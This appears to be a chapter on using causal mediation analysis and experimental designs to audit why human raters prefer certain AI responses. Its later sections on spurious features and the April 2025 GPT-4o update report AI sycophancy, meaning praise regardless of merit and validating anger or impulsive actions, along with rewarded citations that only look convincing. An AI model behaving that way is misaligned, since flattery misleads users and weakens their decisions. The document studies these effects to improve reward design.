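A randomized experiment can show that confident wording makes raters more likely to choose a response, but not why. Raters may think a confident response is more accurate, or they may just prefer reading it. Giving raters a fact-checking tool might remove the advantage if it comes from perceived accuracy but would do little if it comes from taste, so a developer would respond differently in the two cases.

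Mediation analysis estimates how much of a feature's effect on raters' choices passes through a perception, such as how accurate the response seems. This quantity is usually defined as the natural indirect effect. Estimating it requires evidence on whether editing the feature changes how accurate the response seems, and whether seeming accurate changes the choice. Randomizing the edit is enough to establish the first effect, but the second is much harder to establish because the auditor has not randomized the raters' impressions.

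### The classical and modern estimates

Let T be 1 for the confident version of a response and 0 for the original. M is the rater's rating of its accuracy, and Y is 1 if the rater chooses it. The classical method, which Baron and Kenny popularized in 1986, fits two regressions and multiplies two of the coefficients:

```
M = constant + a × T + error
Y = constant + c × T + b × M + error

indirect effect = a × b
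direct effect   = c
```

Suppose confident wording raises a response's perceived accuracy by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point goes with a 6-percentage-point higher chance that the response is chosen. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.5 × 6 = 3 percentage points.

Baron and Kenny also told researchers to check first that the total effect was significant. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) shows that this step is unnecessary, because direct and indirect effects can cancel. For example, confidence might help a response by making it seem accurate and hurt it just as much by making it seem arrogant.

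The product assumes that a favorable perception is worth the same with and without the edit. The modern estimator drops this assumption and works with almost any kind of model:

1. Predict the perception from the version and from background characteristics X, such as the rater's expertise and the type of prompt.
2. Predict the choice from the version, the perception and X.
3. Keep the version fixed and predict the choice twice, once with the perceptions that the confident version produces and once with those that the original produces.
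4. Average the difference, and repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to measure the uncertainty.

```
indirect effect(t) = average over X of the sum over m of
    E[Y | T = t, M = m, X] × ( P(M = m | T = 1, X) − P(M = m | T = 0, X) )
```

Here t is the version held fixed. Setting t to 1 or 0 gives the two indirect effects, which were 0.12 and 0.09 in the lists example. When the perception has only two values, the formula reduces to the edit's effect on the perception multiplied by the difference in choices between raters with and without that perception.

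### Sequential ignorability

Both estimates have a causal meaning only under an assumption called sequential ignorability. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto state it in two parts, where ⊥ means "is independent of":

```
(1)  { Y(t′, m), M(t) }  ⊥  T      given X
(2)  Y(t′, m)  ⊥  M(t)             given T = t and X
```

The first part means that, among cases with the same background characteristics, the version is as good as randomly assigned. An experiment guarantees this. The second part means that among raters who saw the same version and share the same X, the perception is also as good as random. Raters who find the response accurate must not differ from the others in any further way that affects their choices. (Each perception must also have some chance of occurring with each version.)

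*Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that no experiment can guarantee the second part of the assumption. The versions t and t′ may differ, so the assumption connects a rater's perception of one version with the same rater's choice about another.

X can include only characteristics determined before the edit. If confident wording also makes a response seem more fluent, and fluency affects both perceived accuracy and the choice, the assumption fails even if the auditor measured fluency perfectly. Adjusting for fluency would require a further assumption, such as the edit having the same direct effect at every level of perceived accuracy.

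Randomizing the treatment can make a mediation claim look more secure than it is. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 770 students either an adaptive or a fixed sequence of practice problems. The adaptive sequence raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, and a mediation analysis suggested that greater engagement was responsible. Random assignment is enough to support the effect on scores, but the claim about engagement also depends on engaged students not differing from the rest in unmeasured ways that affect exam scores, such as ambition.

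### A perception that has no effect

A hypothetical experiment shows how large the error can be. Raters are randomly shown either an original response or a version edited to sound confident. Half the responses are high quality and half are low quality. Quality affects both how accurate a response seems and how often raters choose it, but seeming accurate has no effect on the choice.

| | Low quality, original | Low quality, edited | High quality, original | High quality, edited |
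|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seems accurate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Chosen | 30% | 40% | 70% | 80% |

The edit raises a response's chance of being chosen by 0.10 at either level of quality. All of this effect is direct, so the true indirect effect is zero.

An analyst who hasn't measured quality will see something else. Among originals that seem accurate, 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% are of high quality, so raters choose 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of them. Among originals that seem inaccurate, only a third are of high quality, and raters choose 43.3%. The same calculation for the edited responses completes the table:

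| | Seems inaccurate | Seems accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3% | 60.0% | 16.7 points |
| Edited | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |

The edit also raises the share of responses that seem accurate from 40% to 60%. The analyst multiplies the two differences:

```
estimated indirect effect = 0.20 × 0.167 = 0.033
estimated direct effect   = 0.10 − 0.033 = 0.067
```

Mediation analysis therefore attributes a third of the effect to perception, even though perception caused none of it. A statistical test couldn't reveal the error, because these percentages would be the same if quality didn't matter and seeming accurate really did raise the chance of being chosen by 16.7 points.

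This is a general problem. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, calculated the range of indirect effects compatible with an experiment that randomizes only the treatment, when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no measures. Without further assumptions, that range always includes zero, so the experiment can't show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

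One improvement is to have several raters read each version of each response and compare only raters who read the same text. This holds quality constant, so the estimate in the invented example is correctly zero. But raters of the same text can still differ in ways that affect both their perceptions and their choices.

### Halo effects and the order of questions

In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression of a response influences their ratings of its specific qualities. A rater who likes a response for its friendly opening may rate it as accurate and also choose it. Perceived accuracy will then predict the choice without having caused it. Comparing raters of the same text doesn't remove this problem, because some raters like the text more than others do.

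Hosking and colleagues found evidence of halo effects in their first study, which covered 900 texts, most of them written by four AI models. One group of raters marked each text for ten types of error, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. As an attention check, the study paired some prompts with a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these mismatched responses as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Raters had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request, and a mismatched response should be no more likely to contain false statements than a matched one. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression that influenced their other judgments.

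The halo didn't extend to repetition, refusals or formatting errors, which raters didn't report more often in the mismatched responses. These are easier to see than factual errors, so impressions may matter most when checking takes effort. If so, perceived accuracy is among the riskier mediators to measure.

Asking raters about their perceptions can also change their choices. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores from the raters who had checked for errors and from raters who hadn't. In almost every case, the error-checkers' scores correlated more strongly with the reported errors. They attribute this to priming, meaning that the list of errors influenced what raters then thought about. A halo effect could also contribute, because the error-checkers supplied both the scores and the error reports.

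Asking raters about their perceptions after they choose has a different drawback, since they may report perceptions that justify their choice. An auditor can randomize which question comes first and include a group that only chooses. If the edit's total effect on choices differs between the groups, asking about perceptions has interfered with the choice.

### How assertive wording hides errors

In their second study, described earlier, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the tone and complexity of responses and tested whether assertive or complex language makes errors harder to notice. The study covered 1,500 responses from five models, including a baseline without those instructions. One group of raters scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity.

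The researchers also checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves, as an estimate of the true rates. These are the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by raters | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
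| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported the fewest factual errors in assertive responses, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in those responses as in cautious ones. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't explain why the assertive responses seemed more accurate. Raters' reports of factual errors hardly varied with the complexity of the language.

The researchers' percentages are imprecise. If they divided their 300 responses evenly, each percentage is based on at most 60 responses. The gap between raters and researchers was about 17 points larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones, with a standard error of roughly 8 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased.

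The study tested some links in the path from assertive wording to a higher rating and left others open:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to perceived errors | Experimental, but the instruction changed more than tone |
| Hidden instruction to overall quality score | Experimental, with the same limitation; cautious responses scored lowest |
| Perceived errors to overall quality score | Association only |
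| Share of the effect that passes through perceived errors | Not estimated |

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the direction of causation. People may prefer assertive responses, or good responses may seem more assertive. In the first study, reports of factual errors predicted lower scores, though much less strongly than refusals did. Neither result shows that a response would have scored higher if raters had thought it more accurate.

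Using separate groups kept the error questions from influencing the main quality scores, but it also meant that no rater gave both a perception and a score free of that influence. An analyst could average each response's ratings and compare responses, but differences in quality would then confound the second link, as in the invented example.

The cautious instruction produced extra refusals, which led raters to report more irrelevance and formatting errors and probably lowered the quality scores too. Refusal is therefore a confounder that the instruction created. This is another problem for mediation, because sequential ignorability doesn't allow such confounders.

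### Experiments on the perception itself

In an influential 2010 critique of mediation analysis in psychology, Bullock, Green and Ha argued that measuring a mediator without randomizing it brings back the confounding that experiments are meant to avoid. They also warned that manipulating the mediator is no easy solution, because an intervention may change several mediators at once and effects vary between people.

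The second warning rules out an obvious approach, which is to show in one experiment that the edit changes perceptions and in another that perceptions change choices. In *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022), both average effects are +0.2 but the indirect effect is −0.2. An invented group of raters shows how this can happen. Suppose the mediator is whether a response seems written by an expert, which some raters like and others find off-putting:

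| Share of raters | Confident wording makes it seem | Seeming expert | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Expert | Loses their choice | −1 |
| 10% | Not expert | Loses their choice | +1 |
| 60% | The same as before | Wins their choice | 0 |
| Average | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

The raters who like expertise are the ones whose impression doesn't change with the wording. Two separate experiments would find a positive link from wording to impression and another from impression to choice, even though the response loses more choices than it gains when the wording changes raters' impressions.

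Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto accept that a single experiment with a measured mediator is hard to justify, and they propose designs with different assumptions. In each of the designs below, the auditor sets the perception, or at least tries to influence it:

| Design | What raters do | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | One group reads a random version, rates it and chooses. Another chooses after the auditor has set both the version and the perception. | Setting the perception affects the choice in no other way. The edit and the perception don't interact for any rater. |
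| Crossover | Each rater rates one version and chooses, then sees the other version with the perception held at its first value. | Setting the perception affects the choice in no other way. The first version doesn't influence the second choice. |
| Encouragement | As in the parallel or crossover design, but the auditor only nudges raters toward a perception. | The nudge works only through the perception. The results describe the raters whose perceptions it changes. |

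The parallel design estimates the direct effect in the second group and subtracts it from the total effect in the first. In the invented example with high- and low-quality responses, raters in the second group would choose 50% of the originals and 60% of the edits whether or not the responses seemed accurate. The direct effect would be 0.10, the same as the total effect, so the estimated indirect effect would correctly be zero.

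The main weakness is the assumption of no interaction, which has to hold for each rater, not just on average. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto describe a population where the interaction averages zero and the method reports no indirect effect, although the true indirect effect is 1, the largest possible. The experiment can reveal an average interaction but not one that cancels out across raters. Without this assumption, the parallel design gives only a range of possible indirect effects, though the range sometimes excludes zero.

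The crossover design addresses the missing counterfactual more directly. Some raters see the original first and form an impression of its accuracy. The auditor then shows them the confident version while somehow holding that impression fixed, and records their choice. The indirect effect is how often raters choose the confident version when they see it first, minus how often they choose it in this second stage.

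This is probably the least practical of the designs for AI responses. Raters who have just read the original will remember it, and noticing the change in tone may affect how they judge the second version. An auditor can partly test for this by letting some raters judge the second version freely and comparing them with raters who saw that version first. Even if the two groups agree, the auditor still has to find a way to hold a rater's impression fixed.

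### Telling raters the facts

The most practical way to set perceived accuracy is to tell raters how accurate the response is. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) recommend randomizing both the feature and whether people receive information about the mediator. In an audit, half the raters would compare responses as usual, and the other half would also read a note saying an expert had checked the facts and found no errors.

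The first half gives the total effect of confident wording and the second half gives its controlled direct effect when accuracy isn't in doubt. Acharya and colleagues call the difference the eliminated effect. It requires no assumption that perceptions are as good as random, but it isn't the same as the indirect effect:

```
eliminated effect = total effect − controlled direct effect
                  = indirect effect + interaction
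```

In the lists example, the total effect was 0.26 and the indirect effect, with lists kept in place, was 0.12. If the auditor convinced every rater that the response was complete, the effect of lists would fall to 0.20, so the eliminated effect would be 0.06. If the auditor convinced every rater that it was incomplete, the effect would fall to 0.10 and the eliminated effect would be 0.16. The interaction is −0.06 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so the eliminated effect can be smaller or larger than the indirect effect.

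Giving people information can even strengthen an effect. In one experiment that Acharya and colleagues analyzed, Americans were less willing to support a preemptive strike on a democracy than on a nondemocracy, and this difference grew when the researchers told them how threatening the country was. Similarly, if confidence matters more to raters after fact-checking, perceived accuracy may still play a role.

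The design assumes that believing a response is accurate has the same effect whether the belief came from the note or from the wording. This assumption fails if the note makes raters think the study is about accuracy and give it more weight than usual. A note about something unrelated, such as the response's spelling, would show whether any expert note has an effect, but not whether the accuracy note makes raters care more about accuracy.

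Raters may also doubt the note. Acharya and colleagues show that when people don't fully believe the information, the comparison still measures a combination of indirect and interaction effects, but of the note rather than the belief itself. Asking raters afterwards how accurate they thought the response was would show how well the note worked.

The notes should be true, so an auditor can't tell one rater that a response is accurate and another that the same response contains errors. The simplest solution is to use only responses that have passed a fact-check and to vary whether raters know this. The result then applies only to accurate responses, and doesn't show how confidence affects the choice when raters know that a response is wrong.

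### Separate groups for beliefs and choices

Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, propose a design that can estimate the indirect effect without asking anyone for both a perception and a choice. It randomly divides people into three groups:

1. The first group sees a random version and states a belief about the mediator, without choosing.
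2. The second group chooses after the researcher has randomized both the version and the information about the mediator.
3. The third group sees a random version and chooses, with no information about the mediator.

In the lists example, data from the first group would show that lists raise the share of responses that seem complete from 40% to 70%. Data from the second would give the win rates for each combination of lists and completeness. Together they give the predicted win rates of 0.73 and 0.47, the total effect of 0.26, and its direct and indirect parts. The third group measures the total effect directly. If that measurement were only 0.15, either an assumption or one of the statistical models would be wrong.

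Agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, since errors in the direct and indirect effects can cancel. The main assumption, called principal ignorability, is that among people with the same background characteristics, how the edit changes a person's belief is unrelated to how that person would choose. It would fail if people who take confidence as a sign of accuracy also cared more about accuracy. Recording characteristics that predict people's beliefs, such as their knowledge of the subject, makes the assumption more plausible.

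Aklin and colleagues tested the design on choices between hypothetical candidates for mayor. Much of the effect of a candidate's race came from what race led people to believe about the candidate's party. The effect of political experience was mostly direct. Comparing experiments with and without party labels, which gives the eliminated effect, didn't always show whether there was an indirect effect.

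Researchers are still developing these designs, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists experiments for mediation among the open problems in causal inference. For most audits, the design that uses a truthful note and estimates the eliminated effect is a sensible choice because it needs the fewest assumptions. The three-group design is worth the extra work if the auditor needs the indirect effect and can credibly set the perception to each value.

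### How strong a confounder would have to be

If an auditor has only measured perceptions, sensitivity analysis can show how easily confounding could explain the result. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto use the correlation ρ between the error terms in the regressions for M and Y. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The auditor recalculates the indirect effect for other values of ρ and reports the value at which the effect is zero.

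For a single confounder, the size of ρ has a simple interpretation:

```
ρ² = (share of unexplained variation in perception due to the confounder)
   × (share of unexplained variation in choice due to the confounder)
```

In the invented example with high- and low-quality responses, the false indirect effect of 0.033 disappears at a ρ of about 0.16. Quality needs to explain only about 16% of the remaining variation in both perceptions and choices. That is quite plausible, so an auditor should treat the estimate as weak evidence of mediation.

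Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's own example is a stronger result. In an earlier experiment, 136 students watched a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a free-speech issue or a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance for the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, although this total effect wasn't statistically significant. The mediation analysis attributed 0.51 points of the drop to greater concern about public order. That estimate falls to zero only when ρ reaches −0.68, so a confounder would have to explain about 68% of the remaining variation in both concern and tolerance, or more of one and less of the other.

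The confounder would also have to affect concern and tolerance in opposite directions. The most obvious candidate, conservatism, probably increased both, so accounting for it would make the indirect effect larger. In preference audits, ignoring a confounder usually exaggerates the indirect effect instead. For example, a halo effect makes raters both see a response as more accurate and prefer it more often, so ignoring it overstates the role of perceived accuracy.

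This sensitivity analysis covers only confounders that precede the edit, not refusals, fluency or anything else that the edit changes. A large critical value of ρ is therefore reassuring about differences between raters but not about a badly controlled edit.

### Several linked perceptions

Confident wording may make a response seem more accurate, more expert and more complete. An auditor might measure all three perceptions and calculate a separate product for each. *Joint Adaptive Penalty for Unbalanced Mediation Pathways* (Jiang, Sankaran and He, 2025) gives conditions under which these products measure separate indirect effects. The mediators can be correlated through a shared cause that precedes the treatment, but one mediator must not influence another.

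Raters' perceptions probably violate this condition. A rater who thinks an expert wrote a response is likely to assume it is accurate. Perceived expertise then affects both perceived accuracy and the choice, which makes it another confounder created by the edit.

Lupparelli, Nuti and colleagues (2026), in *Regression-based approach for natural direct and indirect relative risk*, review several ways to handle linked mediators:

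- If the order of influence is known, path-specific effects can trace particular routes, such as from wording to expertise to accuracy to choice.
- If the order is unknown, interventional effects give each person a perception drawn at random from those that a version produces, instead of the one that person would have formed. Rockwell and colleagues note that this avoids combining a person's responses to two different versions.
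- If the order doesn't matter, a joint indirect effect measures what passes through all the perceptions together.

The joint effect is usually the best starting point for an audit because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether perceived expertise shapes perceived accuracy or the reverse. It still requires sequential ignorability for the whole set of perceptions, which a halo effect would violate just as it does for a single perception. The auditor also can't use the joint effect to decide between remedies. If 6 points of a 10-point advantage pass through perceived accuracy, expertise and completeness together, a fact-checking tool might remove most of those 6 points or almost none. Giving the tool to a random half of the raters would show how much of the advantage it removes.

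## Deciding whether a rewarded feature is spurious

Whether a rewarded feature is spurious depends on what the developer wants the ratings to measure. Suppose experiments show that a friendly tone makes raters more likely to choose a response. The tone is spurious if the developer wants correct tax advice, but not if the developer wants an assistant that people enjoy talking to, because friendliness contributes to that goal.

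Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, argue that no statistic calculated from texts, features and labels can determine whether a rewarded feature is spurious. Even a complete causal diagram would only show every path from the feature to the choice, and someone would still have to argue that one of those paths is illegitimate. An auditor should therefore write down the target before seeing any estimates, to avoid calling a feature spurious just because it looks bad.

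### When raters overvalue a feature

Many features add something to the target but win more choices than they deserve. One way to judge this is to compare a feature's effect with the effect of something the developer definitely wants, such as accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how people weigh accuracy against thirteen other features. A language model scored the accuracy of each response from 0 to 10. The estimates below control for which model wrote the response and describe a voter with average tastes on an average prompt:

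| Difference between two otherwise identical responses | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 6 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 1.01 | 73% |
| Includes a table | 0.16 | 54% |
| Appears on the right | 0.02 | 50% |

The analysis uses the logarithm of length, and the spread of lengths in the sample suggests that an increase of one standard deviation roughly triples a response's length. Tripling the length therefore wins about as many votes as raising the accuracy score from 6 to 10, where a 6 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim. A developer who would much rather fix such an error than triple the length has reason to think these voters overvalue length.

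The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Longer responses may contain useful material that an accuracy score ignores. The scores are also noisy, which tends to make accuracy look less important than it is. A second model that rescored a sample agreed with the first 81% of the time on whether accuracy was low, medium or high. The 0.39 is only an association, because nobody edited the responses to change their length.

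### Three criteria for a spurious feature

An auditor can test a feature against the target in three ways:

1. Does adding the feature improve an outcome that someone has checked independently of the ratings?
2. Do raters endorse the feature's influence once they know about it?
3. Does the feature keep its value when a developer trains a model to produce it?

The details depend on the feature:

| Feature | Independent outcome | Question for informed raters | What training might produce |
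|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Whether readers can solve the problem they asked about | Would you still choose the longer answer if the shorter one made the same points? | Repetition |
| Refusals | Whether a full answer would have enabled harm, including to other people | Would you accept this refusal as a rule for all users? | Too few refusals of dangerous requests |
| Flattery | Whether users make better decisions | Would you value the praise if everyone received it? | Praise regardless of merit |
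| Citations | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Would you still choose this answer if the links were broken? | Citations that only look convincing |

The independent outcome is usually the most informative criterion, as long as the auditor tests whether the feature improves the outcome or only occurs alongside it. In an invented example, 80% of responses with citations are accurate, compared with 60% of those without. Citations are a useful sign of accuracy here, so raters who can't check the facts have good reason to favor them.

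Now suppose a developer rewards citations, and the model learns to add them to every answer without checking any more facts. Accuracy is still 65%, because citations had been a sign of careful work and adding them didn't make the work more careful. The auditor could have predicted this by adding citations to a sample of uncited answers and having experts check whether the answers became more accurate or easier to verify.

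Fradkin and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions based on the tastes of simulated users, then used their estimates to predict how those users would vote on the personalized responses. These responses had a predicted win rate of 68%, and links accounted for 42% of the gain over fresh responses generated without the instructions. But the estimates assign a link the same value whether or not it works, and the researchers warn that some of the added links may not work. If links were worth nothing, the predicted win rate would fall to 61%.

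Whether raters endorse an influence is easiest to judge when nobody would defend it. Few people, for example, would want an assistant trained on their tendency to choose whatever is on the right. For other features, asking raters to defend a past choice is a poor test, because the choice-blindness experiment showed that people will often justify a choice they didn't make. A better test is to give raters the missing information and let them choose again. An auditor could tell a random half of the raters which links work and see how much their preference for responses with citations changes.

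Raters can also endorse an influence that the developer should reject. Arena voters dislike refusals, and many might still dislike them after learning what a dangerous answer could enable. The person asking benefits from a full answer, but other people may suffer the harm. If the developer's target includes those people's safety, the raters' informed approval isn't enough to justify rewarding that influence.

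An auditor needs data on outcomes as well as ratings to judge whether a reward for flattery is spurious. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to responses that took their side in a conflict, but those responses also made them less willing to repair the relationship. The higher ratings are appropriate if the target is a pleasant conversation, but misleading if the target is good advice about the conflict.

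### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to make this judgment about a deployed product after an update released on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions in ways the company hadn't intended.

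The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable responses, and said this probably amplified the shift. Before the release, automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small randomized test had seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tested specifically for sycophancy.

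This account documents that OpenAI trained on user feedback and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but it doesn't establish how much of the change the feedback caused. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI didn't publish separate results for each. OpenAI's explanation is plausible given earlier research by Sharma and colleagues. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes their finding that responses matching a user's views were more likely to win in existing preference data. But that research can't show what happened in this training run.

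The randomized test similarly supports only the conclusion that users liked the update as a whole, at least at first. They may have liked the fresher data or something else about it. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether the user was rewarding praise or a correct answer that happened to contain praise. To separate these causes, OpenAI could have trained versions with and without the feedback signal, and with and without the other changes, then compared how sycophantic they were. In a separate experiment, it could have varied only the praise in a response and recorded which button users pressed.

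OpenAI didn't need to resolve these questions to withdraw the update, because it didn't intend the model to behave this way, whatever the cause. The causal questions matter more for preventing a recurrence, since removing the feedback signal would do little good if the main problem lay elsewhere.

### Differences between people

A feature can be valuable to some people and unwelcome to others. Fradkin and colleagues estimated both the average taste for each feature and how much tastes vary. They assumed that tastes for style follow a bell curve, which gives the share of users who dislike a feature:

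```
share who dislike the feature = Φ(−average taste / standard deviation)
```

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For emoji, the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so the share is Φ(−0.10), or 46%.

| Feature | Average taste | Standard deviation | Prefer less or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Tables | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |

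The average effect of emoji is small, but users differ widely. A user whose preference for emoji is one standard deviation above the average would choose the version with emoji about 75% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below it only 29% of the time. If the developer wants to give each user a response they like, it makes sense to adapt to the user instead of removing emoji for everyone. If the developer wants accurate responses, emoji are irrelevant, even for users who like them.

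The percentages in the last column are estimates from the fitted curve, as was the similar estimate for length in PRISM, so they depend on the curve having the right shape. The analysis also treats every vote as independent, because Arena links few votes to the same person. The 46% could therefore be people who always dislike emoji, or it could partly reflect people who like them in casual conversation and dislike them at work. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these possibilities without following the same users for longer.

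The accuracy estimate shows how much such assumptions can matter. The main model assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, and it estimates that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data just as well. It seems more likely that some of these users disagreed with the automated accuracy scores than that they wanted to be misinformed.

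### Differences between prompts

The value of a feature also depends on the request. Extra length might help someone follow a repair manual but hinder someone who wants a phone number. Fradkin and colleagues summarized each prompt with three scores that predict which features tend to win. A response one standard deviation longer had a win rate of 60%, which rose to 66% when the prompt's second score was one standard deviation higher. An auditor should therefore test a feature separately on different kinds of prompt.

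As in regressions on existing comparisons, an analyst can mistake users' own tastes for an effect of the prompts they write. In an example from *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, medical experts ask more questions about niche topics, receive answers with more jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. Invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other users 30% of the time, whatever the topic. Experts write 90% of the niche prompts and 10% of the everyday ones:

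```
niche prompts:     0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%
everyday prompts:  0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%
```

An analyst who doesn't know who the experts are may conclude that niche topics call for jargon. A patient who asks about a rare disease would then get a technical answer, although such patients choose technical answers only 30% of the time.

Randomly assigning prompts removes this confounding but not the differences between raters. If half the raters are experts, the technical answer wins 55% of the time on both kinds of prompt. That average matches neither group's preferences, and a developer who relied on it would still give patients too much jargon. The auditor also needs to record each rater's expertise and estimate the two groups' preferences separately, which is possible only if both groups judge both kinds of prompt.

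Jargon may also be spurious for one group but not the other. An expert might use a precise term to find the right treatment guideline, while a patient might just be impressed by it. Checking what each group understood after reading would help distinguish these cases.

### Labels without a stable preference

All of this assumes that raters have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference. One PRISM participant saw the model respond to "Hello" with the same offer of help three times, and rated the response 10, 50 and 100.

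In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, so the inconsistency wasn't random noise that would cancel out.

The measure of inconsistency is questionable, however. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Suppose a rater scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from innocent to dangerous. If the rater's scores on random prompts are equally spread out, the measure is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A rater who rates everything in the theme as very harmful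 would look more consistent. This may explain part of the 13-point difference, and filtering could therefore remove some of the most discerning raters.

The 18.6% figure is therefore better evidence that the verdicts depend on who does the rating than that 18.6% of them were wrong. Removing the same number of raters at random would be a useful comparison, because close majorities can change whenever the panel changes. The raters also judged how harmful prompts were, and choices between two responses may be more stable.

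A stronger defense of current practice is that inconsistent choices can still contain information. Someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a statistical model with separate parameters for each rater can estimate how weak it is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct as they answer, but object that such a model doesn't distinguish a weak preference from a reaction to wording or an answer with no preference behind it, and that each of these needs a different remedy.

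The reply is particularly convincing for randomized experiments on features, where random answers shrink an effect but don't create one. An experiment can still detect a systematic reaction to a superficial feature, and the criteria above can then help decide whether that feature is spurious.

Auditors can check whether judgments are stable with few extra ratings by showing raters some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and using at least 15 to 20 repeated items to judge an individual rater. This check would miss raters who consistently misunderstand the question, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring".

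### Could distressed raters prefer different responses?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that labels could also mislead because of stress on raters, whose work can involve repeated exposure to violent or abusive material. They hypothesize that raters under sustained stress come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. If this raised the win rate of such responses by 15 points in 20% of labels, the overall win rate would rise by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift.

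These numbers are illustrative, and there is no direct evidence yet that the effect exists. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare AI responses. If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for validation should grow as they see more distressing content. It would be less plausible if this preference stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

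Testing this requires records that companies don't normally publish. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study that anyone could run, in which three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 would respond to 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable and can detect differences between the versions, but not whether raters' stress caused those differences.

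A company could test part of the hypothesis without exposing raters to more distressing material by randomizing whether the distressing tasks already on a rater's schedule come before or after a set of ordinary comparisons. If raters chose validating responses more often after the distressing tasks, that would support a short-term effect, though not the lasting change the hypothesis describes. Even then, the preference might be spurious for ordinary users but a good guide to what distressed users want.

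### Testing an audit on a planted artifact

An auditor can test whether a procedure detects spurious features by deliberately adding one to the data. Spangher and colleagues did this with jokes from Reddit, using upvotes to measure preference. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The mark alone then predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70, although no reader had seen it.

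They wrote two criteria that detected the mark. One described it plainly, and the other disguised it as a matter of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". A language model scored the jokes on both criteria and on two genuine ones, such as whether the joke has a clear reveal. The audit then applied several statistical tests:

| Test | Result for the planted criteria |
|---|---|
| Do the scores still predict popularity after the words are shuffled? | Missed both |
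| Do simple surface features, including the mark, explain the scores? | Flagged both |
| Do the scores match those of a classifier that looks for telltale character patterns? | Flagged both |
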